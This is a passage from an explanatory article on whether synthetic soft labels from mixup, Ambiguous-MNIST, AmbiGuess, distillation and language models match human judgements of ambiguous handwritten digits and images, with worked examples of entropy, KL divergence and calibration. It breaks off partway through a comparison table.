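# Can model-generated labels stand in for human judgement of ambiguous images?

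## What makes an image ambiguous, and how can a label record it?

An image is ambiguous when competent people can reasonably read it in more than one way. An invented example is a handwritten digit with a straight stem on the right and, at the upper left, a curve whose ends almost meet. Half of the people who see it read a 4 with a cramped top, and half read a 9 that the writer did not quite close. Real scripts contain such pairs. In the handwritten Burmese digits of *BHDD* (2026), 0 and 1 differ only in whether a circle closes or has a small gap. A neural network confused those two 24 times, more often than any other pair.

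Image classifiers are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers train and test them on labelled examples. Most datasets of such examples are made by asking one person for one label per picture, as Collins, Bhatt and Weller note in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022). Models now do a growing share of the labelling, and some of them supply probabilities instead of a single class. A model might give the digit above 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9. These numbers look like the shares of people who would choose each digit, but they may not match those shares. Checking this requires a record of what people actually see and a way to compare it with the model's numbers.

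### Ambiguity and its neighbours

Annotators, the people who label a dataset, disagree for several reasons, and some of them have nothing to do with ambiguity.

The simplest case is a wrong label. If a dataset lists the 4-or-9 digit as a 2, nobody who looks at it will agree, and correcting the label solves the problem. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021), on the machine transcription of 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes, includes a case where a human transcriber entered 533 for a code that was 555. It is not always so clear whether a label is wrong. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out that a digit written by someone under instruction to write a 7 is a 7 by intent, even if most other people read it as a 1. Whether "7" is then an error depends on whether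 the label is meant to record the writer's intention or the readers' impression. Labels meant to reflect human judgement need to record the readers' impression.

Carelessness is another source of disagreement. Someone sees a 4 and clicks 9, or clicks anything to finish. This is not rare online. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) dropped 154 of the 400 participants in its digit-reading experiment because of their answers on check trials. One way to tell carelessness from ambiguity is to show people the same picture twice. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants gave 17% of the repeated images a different label the second time, but when they checked their own answers they found at most two slips per 100 images. People probably undercount their own mistakes a little, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the changed answers were honest changes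 of mind.

An unreadable image supports no reading, whereas the 4-or-9 digit supports two. If a digit is smeared badly enough, readers' answers will scatter over all ten numerals. A task that forces everyone to pick a numeral blurs this difference, because even people who can't read the image must choose one. Some images are borderline. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), which describes a method for generating ambiguous digits, shows one that is close to invalid, though a viewer who knows that it should be both a 1 and a 4 can find them.

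An image can also seem ambiguous because the viewer lacks knowledge. The 555 in the occupation codes was hard to read because the top strokes of the 5s had shifted up and to the right, which people unfamiliar with those records would not recognise. Their doubt would go away with experience. By contrast, some numerals in the medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts of *ATHAAR* (2026) are variant forms whose reading is open even to an expert. Ambiguity also depends on how the image is shown and what context the viewer has. Elsewhere in the manuscripts, the scribe left out the dots that distinguish letters with the same base form, and only the surrounding text can settle the word. Similarly, the 4-or-9 digit might be perfectly clear inside a known postcode.

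Ambiguity also depends on the question. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, trace ambiguous labels to the picture, the background of the person looking, and the wording of the task. The title is an example of a wording problem. Even if a photograph of a painted bird is sharp, people will disagree about whether "bird" applies. Of 10,668 pairs of an image and a proposed label, 38.5% were ambiguous, meaning that neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the answers. That share is a poor guide to ordinary datasets, because the pairs were harder than usual by design. They came from a contest to find pictures that a machine had labelled wrongly.

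Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric (in the data) and epistemic (in the model). Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what remains when the model is perfect and several labels are still plausible for the same input. A perfect model of human readers would stay evenly split on the 4-or-9 digit no matter how many digits it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as an unusual but legible style of 4, and more training data can remove it. Although aleatoric uncertainty is often called irreducible, Gala notes that this holds only while the way of producing the data stays fixed. A better sensor or more careful annotators can reduce it.

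### Hard labels, soft labels and entropy

A hard label names one class and records no uncertainty. For the example, it is "4", or equivalently a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the place for 4 and zeros elsewhere. A soft label spreads probability over several classes, here 0.5 on 4 and 0.5 on 9. A human soft label is a soft label based on several people's answers. A synthetic label, which can be hard or soft, is computed by a model or a generating procedure without a person judging the item. Human label variation means differences between the labels that competent people give to the same item.

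The top class of a soft label, also called the mode or argmax, is the class with the most probability or votes. If ten people were asked about the digit, six might say 4, which would make the soft label 0.6/0.4 and the top class 4. The next ten might well favour 9, and a dataset built on majority votes would then label the same image 9. Hard labels can also conceal very large differences between images. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) looked at pictures officially labelled "cat" in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The share of people who agreed that a picture showed a cat ranged from 4% to 100%. For some of these pictures, the majority had voted for a dog, a frog or a deer.

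Entropy condenses the spread of a soft label into one number. Multiply each probability by its logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, a hard label has an entropy of 0, a 0.9/0.1 split has 0.33, an even split between two classes has 0.69, and an even split over all ten digits has 2.30. Some researchers rescale these values. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) divides them by the logarithm of the number of classes so that they always lie between 0 and 1, and on that scale the 4-or-9 digit scores 0.30. Entropy does not show which classes share the probability. A model that split its probability evenly between 0 and 6 for this digit would match the human entropy exactly, even though people see a 4 or a 9.

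### Three ways to ask people

The most direct approach is to collect one vote each from many people. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 to create CIFAR-10H. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution, 32 by 32 pixels, makes people's answers vary. Through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels as quickly and accurately as they could. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the team removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. That left 511,400 votes, about 51 per image (range 47 to 63). An image's soft label is each class's share of its votes.

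This method can miss an individual annotator's doubt. Collins and colleagues give the extreme case in which every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. All of them vote for the first class, so the soft label gives it a probability of 100%. For the 4-or-9 digit, a vote share of 0.5 could mean that annotators were confident but disagreed, or that they were all unsure and guessed.

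Collins and colleagues asked each person for probabilities. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S (some later work calls it CIFAR-S), covers 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because the CIFAR-10H votes had high entropy. The 248 participants gave the most probable class a number from 0 to 100, could add a second class with its own number, and ticked every class the image was definitely not. They also considered how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. Any leftover probability goes to the classes the person had not ruled out. For example, if someone labelling a digit this way gave 60% to 4 and 30% to 9, and ruled out everything else but 7, the last 10% would go to 7. The labels come from about six people per image, and their entropies correlated at 0.60 with those of the CIFAR-10H labels, which come from about 51 people per image. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event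 Classification* describes another dataset, which attaches human uncertainty judgements to noisy video frames.

CIFAR-10S uses fewer annotators per image than CIFAR-10H but takes more of their time in total. Its form took a median of 32 seconds per image, against 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H click, so six careful answers took about 190 seconds and 51 quick ones about 90. The percentages annotators give are also hard to interpret. Collins and colleagues concede that "50%" may not mean the same to two annotators, and Pavlovic and colleagues cite findings from cognitive science that people are poor at estimating their own confidence numerically. Collins and colleagues reply that people can give reliable estimates if the procedure is rigorous, and that forcing them to give one hard answer makes the problem worse. That seems right, but it is an argument against single votes, and annotators can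 express doubt without giving a percentage.

Pavlovic and colleagues use one of them, in which the annotator answers yes, no or unsure for every class. Survey researchers have found that a separate question for each option makes people consider it, whereas people asked to tick all that apply tend to take the first plausible option and think less about the rest. To build the soft label, the team counts a "yes" as 1 and an "unsure" as either 1 or 0.5, depending on the version, then scales each person's weights to sum to 1 and averages them over people. An annotator who says yes to 4 and is unsure about 9 contributes 0.67 to 4 and 0.33 to 9 when "unsure" counts as 0.5. An annotator who says no to all ten digits counts towards an eleventh class, "not a digit", which records the unreadable images that a forced choice hides.

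This format doesn't record degree, so a strong leaning and a faint suspicion can both end up as "unsure". People also differ in how readily they answer "unsure", and the averaging ignores that. The researchers chose the half weight themselves rather than deriving it from the answers. Two firm yeses and two unsures both become 0.5/0.5 after scaling, although accepting both readings is different from being unable to decide, so it makes sense to keep the raw answers. Asking ten questions per image is manageable, but asking a thousand would not be.

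### How many people are enough?

A human soft label is an estimate from a sample, and small samples can miss minority readings. Take a digit that 90% of people read as a 4 and 10% as a 9. The chance that six people all say 4 is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so more than half of such images would look completely clear. If readings were evenly split, all six people would give the same answer only 3% of the time, but the estimated share of 4s would still be rough, with a typical error of about 20 percentage points with six single votes and 7 points with 51. Errors in the shares tend to cancel over many images, but errors in entropy do not, because small panels understate it on average. These errors are a practical reason to ask richer questions when there are only a few annotators, since someone who would have voted 4 can at least mark the 9 as possible.

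Large pools have the opposite problem. Suppose a digit is perfectly clear and each of 51 people independently mislabels it 1% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong vote is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. Counting every image without a unanimous vote as ambiguous would therefore wrongly flag about 40% of such clear digits.

The problem affects how we should read published figures. Singh and Pakrashi count any split as human disagreement and find that the CIFAR-10H annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of images. If no image were ambiguous and every annotator mislabelled 2% of images by accident, the expected share of unanimous images would also be 35.7% (0.98⁵¹). The match is a coincidence, but a 2% error rate is plausible. Participants in *The Confusion is Real* found mistakes in at most 2% of their own answers, and the CIFAR-10H annotators were working fast.

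Some images really do divide people, but probably far fewer than the 64% without a unanimous vote. If slips caused all the disagreement, agreement with the majority would be within a few points of 98% on nearly every image. Schmarje and colleagues instead report an average of 95.4% for CIFAR-10H, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The size of the split is a better guide to ambiguity than whether there is one. One stray vote in 51 gives an entropy of 0.10, compared with 0.69 for the 4-or-9 digit.

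There is no agreed minimum number of human votes per item. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) says that accurately estimating how people divide takes many annotations per item. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human votes on each and three possible answers. They drew panels of 20 votes and compared them with the full 100. Two such panels had almost identical patterns of error, and a language model's errors were far larger than either's. Twenty votes per item therefore seem to be plenty for detecting a large mismatch between a model and people, at least with three classes.

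### Comparing a model's label with a human one

Say a model gives the 4-or-9 digit 0.95 for 4 and 0.05 for 9, while people divide evenly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's distribution approximates the human one:

KL(human ‖ model) = Σ hᵢ ln(hᵢ / mᵢ) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83 nats

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The large contribution here comes from the 9, which half of all people chose but to which the model gave a probability of only 5%. If the model had given it 1%, the divergence would be 1.61, and at 0% it would be infinite. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.49. Pavlovic and colleagues put the human distribution first, so the result measures the extra surprise for someone who relies on the model's probabilities and then sees people's answers. Schmarje and colleagues also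 use KL divergence as their main measure.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, here 0.725/0.275, and averages the two KL divergences, giving 0.14 nats. The result is the same in both directions and never exceeds 0.69 (or 1, with logarithms to base 2). It suits comparisons in which neither distribution is the reference, and Singh and Pakrashi use it to measure how much eight classifiers differ from one another.

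The Brier score sums the squared differences across classes, which here gives 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. (Some authors count only one of two classes, which halves the figure.) Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, notes that the score extends naturally from hard labels to labels that are themselves probabilities, and is lowest when the prediction matches the label. The score depends heavily on the label used. Against the hard label "4", the overconfident model scores 0.005, which is close to perfect. A model that reproduces the human split scores 0.5 against that hard label and 0 against the human soft label.

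Rank correlation compares human and model entropy across a whole dataset. It ranks the images once by human entropy and once by model entropy, then compares the two orders. Spearman's coefficient is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, a model's entropy can be far too low on every image and still give a score of 1, as long as it ranks the images in the same order as human entropy. A high rank correlation can therefore occur with a large KL divergence, so it makes sense to report both.

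Most researchers first use a different measure, expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by the probability of the model's top class, then compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers. This is sensible for clear images, because a model that reads digits with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of them. But ECE can mislead when "right" means agreeing with the majority of people who disagree. Suppose readers split 60/40 on each of 100 digits, and a model reproduces this split exactly. Its top class matches the majority every time, so it is 60% confident and 100% correct, which gives it a poor ECE of 0.4. A model that put 100% on the same classes would get a perfect ECE of 0.

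Baan and colleagues showed the same thing on real votes. An exact copy of the human distributions in ChaosNLI had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, did better at 0.14. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number to make its probabilities flatter or sharper. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

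Calibration can even improve against majority labels while getting worse against the true label probabilities. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset with one cluster of points that divides 70/30 between two classes. Temperature scaling against majority labels cut the ECE on those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% on labels drawn from the true split. More data does not fix the mismatch. In Leznik's simulations, a model that matched the true probabilities exactly had an ECE of 0.115 against rounded-off labels with both 500 and 10,000 examples.

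Tao and colleagues draw the test labels from the human votes, so a model is no longer penalised for justified uncertainty. But ECE still uses only the top probability. A model that assigns a digit probabilities of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9 gets the same score as one that assigns 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 0, even if no human read the digit as a 0.

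## How does a model produce a label that expresses uncertainty?

A data file can label a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 as 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9 even though no person has looked at the image. The 0.6 might be a mixing ratio from a random number generator, the average output of a few small neural networks, or a language model's prediction of how people would vote. These synthetic labels all have the same format, but what the numbers measure depends on the method that produced them.

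### Mixup

Mixup is a training method that creates new examples by blending old ones. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two training images, xᵢ and xⱼ, with hard labels yᵢ and yⱼ, and apply the same coefficient λ, a number between 0 and 1, to both:

new image = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

new label = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image is a clear 4 and the second a clear 9. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the 4 and 50 in the 9 becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. The label becomes 0.7 for 4 and 0.3 for 9. The resulting picture shows a faint 9 behind a stronger 4, rather than a single digit whose top almost closes.

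Zhang and colleagues draw the coefficient at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, in which α sets how even the blends tend to be. At α = 1, their choice for CIFAR-10, every ratio is equally likely. At α = 0.2, which they used for several networks trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, about two-thirds of blends give one image at least 90% of the weight. The program makes new blends throughout training, so there is usually no fixed set of mixup images to inspect.

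The 0.7 therefore measures only how much of the first image went into the blend. Any 4 mixed with any 9 at this ratio gets the same label, whether the strokes line up or the 9 disappears behind the 4. A blend of two different 4s is always labelled 1.0 for 4, however muddled it looks.

Zhang and colleagues justify the formula as a training method, arguing that a classifier's output should change linearly between examples because linear behaviour is one of the simplest possible. On CIFAR-10, mixup cut one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2%. This is good evidence that mixup helps training, but it doesn't test whether a 70% blend looks 70% like a 4. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* by giving the image and the label separate coefficients, and found that people's judgements do not consistently match the mixing ratio.

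### Ambiguous-MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, most of them easy to read. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) wanted to show that a common measure of uncertainty doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. MNIST has too few ambiguous digits to make this problem visible, so they generated a new dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, and published the code in a notebook.

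The images come from a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the code. Here, 784 pixels become 32 numbers. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a small cloud of possible codes for each image, and training penalises clouds that stray far from a standard bell curve. This packs the clouds together, so a point between two of them usually decodes to something that looks like handwriting. Blending the codes of a 4 and a 9 can therefore produce a single digit with a half-closed top, which blending their pixels rarely does.

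The paper describes blending the codes of two digits, while the notebook blends those of two, three or four different digits, using random weights that sum to 1. Unlike mixup, it doesn't use the weights as the label. A blend of 70% 4 and 30% 9 might look like a clear 4, and its label can reflect that.

The labels come from five copies of LeNet, a small digit-reading network. The team trained all five on MNIST with its ordinary hard labels. For each image, a LeNet produces ten raw scores, one per digit, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

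pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

where zᵢ is the raw score for digit i. The average of the five results is the image's soft label.

An average can hide a disagreement among the networks. Suppose all five give the digit 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9. The average is 0.6/0.4. It is also 0.6/0.4 if three networks are certain of a 4 and two are certain of a 9. Mukhoti and colleagues want to keep the first image and discard the second, because networks that are confident but contradict one another have probably met something unlike their training data. They separate the cases by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average of the five entropies:

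MI = H(average label) − average of H(each network's label)

When all five networks output 0.6/0.4, the entropy of the average label and the average entropy of the networks' labels are both 0.67 nats, so the mutual information, which is their difference, is 0. When three networks are certain of one class and two are certain of the other, the average label is still 0.6/0.4, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.67 nats. The notebook discards every image with mutual information above 0.05. It also discards images whose average label has an entropy below 0.05, because they are not ambiguous.

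The five networks used in this filter share a design and a training set, and differ only through chance events such as their random starting weights. If the design or training set makes all of them misjudge a shape in the same way, the mutual information stays low and the image passes. The notebook's stated goal is to produce images that a viewer would recognise as a digit without being certain which one, but no viewer takes part in the selection.

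About 4.2 million images passed, and the classifiers gave most of them high-confidence labels. By the notebook's counts, roughly 93% had an entropy below 0.33, the value for a 0.9/0.1 split. This could be because most blends decode to clear digits or because the networks are overconfident, and the entropies alone are not enough to tell which.

A random sample from this pool would contain few uncertain labels, so the team stratified the sample by entropy. They divided the range from 0.05 to 1.6 into 50 bands and drew a number of images from each proportional to the fifth root of the band's size, so a band with 32 times as many images supplies twice as many. (The paper describes stratifying class by class, but the notebook pools the digits.) Even so, 43% of the 6,024 images drawn for the test set have an entropy below 0.34, so many "ambiguous" digits in this dataset have labels with very little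 uncertainty.

### Why 60,000 images are really 6,000

The paper reports 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Pavlovic and colleagues, who later had people relabel part of the dataset, started from 12,000. The counts differ because of how the labels are stored.

The notebook selects 6,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing, and draws ten hard labels for each at random from the averaged softmax. An image with a probability of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9 might receive seven 4s and three 9s. The data package then lists the image ten times, once with each drawn label. Mukhoti and colleagues confirm in *DDU's Dirty-MNIST* that there are 6,000 unique samples with ten labels each, and that the training and test sets each contain 60,000 image-label pairs. The paper's figure of 10,000 test images matches neither the number of unique images nor the number of pairs in the released test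 set.

Training on ten copies of an image with hard labels is equivalent to training on one copy with a soft label. The usual loss function averages −ln m over the ten labels, where m is the probability that the model in training gives to each label. If seven labels are for one class and three for another, this average equals the loss against a soft label of 0.7/0.3. But drawing the labels at random adds noise. With a true probability of 0.6, the share of 4s among ten labels is typically off by about 15 percentage points. If the classifiers gave an image 0.95 and 0.05, all ten labels would agree 60% of the time, and the image would appear to have a hard label. This probably explains why *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* counts 37% of the supposedly ambiguous inputs as having unambiguous labels.

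Seven 4s and three 9s are ten random draws from one distribution, though they look exactly like the votes of ten annotators. Drawing a thousand would reveal nothing new about the image. Alongside the sampled labels, Mukhoti and colleagues provide a "distributional" version that contains the probabilities themselves.

By default, the package adds a little random noise to every copy of an image so that learning algorithms don't detect and discard the duplicates. A search for identical files will find none unless the user turns the noise off. According to the package's documentation, users should split the data only at multiples of ten, because any other split can put copies of the same image in both parts.

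Pavlovic and colleagues loaded the distributional version without noise and found that 1,392 of the 12,000 images were exact duplicates, leaving 10,608. The sampling code very likely caused the duplicates. Within each entropy band, it picks random entropy values and takes the image with the nearest entropy below each one, without checking whether it has already taken that image. High-entropy images are rare, so it takes the same ones repeatedly. The pool of 4.2 million contained only 26 images with an entropy of at least 1.4, but 156 of the 6,024 test draws are above that level. The code also divides each band's draws between the training and test sets, so the same image can appear in both. Pavlovic and colleagues observed this leakage.

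A value such as 0.6 in an Ambiguous-MNIST label is the average confidence of five networks trained on hard labels, which assign each image a single digit. Those hard labels come from the writing process, as Pavlovic and colleagues explain, so they record what the writer intended rather than what readers saw. The networks may have learned something about which digits look alike, but their training data didn't include how readers split over ambiguous digits.

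### AmbiGuess

Weiss, Gómez and Tonella object in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* that Ambiguous-MNIST is circular for testing supervisors, which are programs that monitor a classifier and flag inputs it is likely to get wrong. Many supervisors use the classifier's own confidence, and Mukhoti and colleagues used classifier confidence to choose and label the dataset's images. These images might therefore be unusually easy to flag for a supervisor that relies on a similar measure, and unusually hard for one that works differently. The team's own generator, AmbiGuess, does not use a classifier.

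It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of digits. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the straight path from the codes for 0 to the codes for 7 may pass through the codes for 4, so the midpoint would be a clear 4 instead of something between a 0 and a 7. Training on only 0s and 7s avoids this because the autoencoder learns no codes for other digits.

This type of autoencoder is called regularised adversarial. Its designers decide in advance where the codes for each class should lie. For example, the codes for 4s might form a round cloud centred on (−3, 0) and those for 9s another centred on (3, 0). A third network, the discriminator, receives a point and a class, and learns to distinguish codes of real images from points drawn at random from that class's intended cloud. Meanwhile, training adjusts the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. When this works, the real codes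 fill the two clouds and leave a gap between them. Points in the gap decode to images between a 4 and a 9.

The discriminator then supplies the label. For a point in the gap, it gives one score for how well the point fits the 4s and another for the 9s. AmbiGuess rescales the two scores to sum to 1, so 0.33 and 0.27, for example, become 0.55 and 0.45. Treating the results as probabilities assumes that both digits are equally common, which seems harmless here.

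The team trained 20 autoencoders for each pair and kept those that passed two checks. The discriminator's accuracy at separating real codes from random points had to be between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to guessing. The discriminator also had to favour the correct digit for more than 90% of ordinary images. The program chooses points by laying a grid over the gap. It ignores cells whose central point has too lopsided a label and, to increase variety, favours cells in which a small step changes the picture a lot. A last filter removes images whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.25 in the test set or 0.4 in the training set.

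AmbiGuess test labels can therefore be no more uneven than 0.625/0.375, and training labels no more uneven than 0.7/0.3, so none are close to certainty, whereas many Ambiguous-MNIST labels are. According to *Mnist-Ambiguous*, the description published with the digit dataset, each image has a probability for every digit, with two above zero, such as 0.54 for 0 and 0.46 for 5. The description marks the annotations as machine-generated. It lists 10,000 training images, although the paper reports 20,000; both list 10,000 test images.

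An AmbiGuess probability reflects where the discriminator places a point relative to two clouds. It may be unreliable because the gap between the clouds, by design, contains few if any codes of real images, which leaves the discriminator almost no training data in the region it must label. The discriminator was accurate on ordinary digits, but that is weak evidence that it gives ambiguous ones the right probabilities, such as 0.54 rather than 0.7. A label also can't include a third reading, so if an image between a 4 and a 7 looks like a 9, its probability for 9 is still zero.

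Weiss and colleagues checked the labels mainly with classifiers, but also inspected samples by eye. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess digits ranked the two intended digits highest on 95% of test images, so the labels are evidently consistent enough to learn. Networks trained only on ordinary MNIST did so on 32%. This lower figure is harder to interpret, because those networks may have failed to detect the intended pair or may have performed poorly because the style of image was unfamiliar. Both figures depend only on which two digits rank highest, so neither tests the probabilities.

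### Label smoothing and distillation

Label smoothing turns a hard label into a soft one by moving a fixed amount of probability to the other classes. With K classes and a smoothing amount ε:

new label = (1 − ε) × hard label + ε/K

Label smoothing is meant to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. With ten digits and a smoothing parameter of ε = 0.1, it gives the labelled digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Every image gets the same spread, so a clear 4 and a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 both have an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the ambiguous digit is labelled 4, then 9 gets no more probability than 0 does. The smoothed label therefore contains no information about the image beyond its original label.

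In distillation, one network (the teacher) labels images and another (the student) learns to reproduce its probabilities, which vary from image to image. A teacher might give a cramped 4 some probability of being a 9 and almost none of being a 0, which helps the student learn which digits are similar. The labels of Ambiguous-MNIST are much like those of a teacher made of five networks.

How much doubt a teacher's label expresses depends partly on the temperature, a number by which practitioners often divide the raw scores before applying softmax, as in temperature scaling. If a teacher gives an image a score of 6 for the digit "4" and 3 for the digit "9", and we ignore the other digits, the label is 0.95/0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73/0.27 at a temperature of 3. People usually choose the temperature that makes the student perform best, which doesn't show how human readers would split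 between the two digits. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that soft labels from teachers and other algorithms can pass on those algorithms' biases. They also cite work in which such labels made a model worse at ranking its own predictions by uncertainty.

### Language and vision-language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A vision-language model does the same but accepts images as well as text, so someone can show the model the digit and ask what it is. Researchers developed the methods below mainly for text, but the same methods work for images with little change.

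Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If 24 of 40 replies are "4" and 16 are "9", the label is 0.6/0.4. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers for each text, ten at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and a temperature of 0 should always select it.

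Inoshita and colleagues stress that counting a model's replies is conceptually distinct from counting people's votes. People differ in background and perception, whereas repeated replies come from one model with randomness that the user controls. The temperatures directly affect the label. If a model's underlying probabilities were 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9", pooling equal numbers of answers from those four temperatures would give about 0.76/0.24 on average. Inoshita and colleagues also report results for each temperature separately, which makes the effect visible.

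A variant that uses less compute is to request many answers in one reply. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a prompt that tells the model to write out 30 samples as a string of option numbers. The paper notes that 30 samples give only a rough estimate. The samples are also not independent draws, because each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones.

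If the model's developer makes token probabilities available, the user doesn't need to sample. They can read off the probabilities for "4" and "9" as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. If the answer is a single token, this gives exactly the distribution that repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would approach. The probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each answer after that particular prompt. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* describes this method as standard practice, but cites findings that the probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. They may still be useful for other purposes. For example, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) studies how much a language-model annotator's probabilities add to a later statistical analysis, which is a different question from whether they reproduce human annotators' votes.

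The remaining method is to ask the model to state the distribution in words, known as a verbalised distribution, for instance with "What percentage of people would read this as a 4?" Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this method with sampling on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They either asked the model what proportion of annotators would give a text a certain label, or asked for the most likely human label and sampled ten answers. In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, the verbalised distribution was better at identifying which texts people disagreed about. It was better at predicting the majority label in only 28% of them.

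Part of this gap may come from the wording of the prompt. If 60% of people read a digit as a 4, the correct answer to "What is the most likely human label?" is "4", so a perfect model would give that answer all ten times, producing a label of 1.0 for 4. Sampling might do better if the model were prompted to give its own reading or to answer as one randomly chosen person. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against sampling with this prompt than against sampling in general.

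Unlike the other numbers, a verbalised distribution is a forecast of what people would say, and a model could in principle make a good one even if it had no trouble reading the digit. The forecast draws on whatever the model has learned about people, and users can add to that. In some of their tests, Ni and colleagues put five examples in the prompt: two texts that annotators agreed were positive cases, two they agreed were negative, and one on which they disagreed. They also trained smaller models directly on the proportions of human votes, which requires thousands of texts with several human labels each. In both cases, the human judgements are of items other than the one the model is labelling.

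The table lists where each procedure gets its probabilities and whether a person's judgement of the item is part of the label.

| Procedure | Source of the probabilities | Human judgement of the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Randomly drawn mixing coefficient | No; the two original images bring their hard labels |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Average softmax of five MNIST classifiers, usually stored as ten random draws | No |
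| AmbiGuess | Discriminator's scores for two digits, rescaled | No |
| Label smoothing | Fixed constant | Only the original hard label, if a person chose it |
| Distillation | Teacher network's softmax at a chosen temperature | No, unless the training also uses the original human label |
| Language model, repeated sampling | Share of replies giving each answer | No |
| Language model, token probabilities | Probability of each answer as the next token | No |
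| Language model, verbalised distribution | Percentages the model writes when asked to predict people's answers | No; examples in the prompt can add judgements of other items |

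## How does fitting patterns in the data differ from encoding human uncertainty?

A synthetic label could match people's answers even though nobody looked at the image, but following a pattern in the data doesn't show that it does. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the labels of Ambiguous-MNIST "capture latent statistical regularities" but "fail to mirror human judgment". Such regularities link pixels to labels. For example, a nearly closed loop at the upper left makes the label 9 more likely. A second network can learn to predict labels that follow these regularities for new images, as networks did with the digit pairs of AmbiGuess, but this only shows that the labels depend consistently on the images. A rule that gave an even split to every digit with thick strokes would be just as easy to learn, yet it would have nothing to do with what people find ambiguous.

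### Four tests

Synthetic labels can resemble human soft labels more or less closely. Four tests, roughly in order of strictness, separate the degrees:

- The aggregate test: over the whole dataset, the average probability of each class and the average entropy match.
- The top-class test: on each image, the same class has the most probability.
- The ranking test: the images with the highest entropy in the human labels also have the highest entropy in the model's.
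- The distribution test: on each image, every probability matches.

Baan and colleagues argue for comparing models with people item by item, and define separate measures for entropy, the order of the classes and the whole distribution. They consider the whole-distribution measure the strictest. It is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human ones.

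An invented example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Three digits could each be a 4 or a 9, and a model gives them the same three labels as people do, but in reverse order. Each label lists the probability of 4 first.

| Image | Human soft label | Human entropy | Model's label | Model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55/0.45 | 0.69 | 0.9/0.1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.7/0.3 | 0.61 | 0.7/0.3 | 0.61 |
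| C | 0.9/0.1 | 0.33 | 0.55/0.45 | 0.69 |

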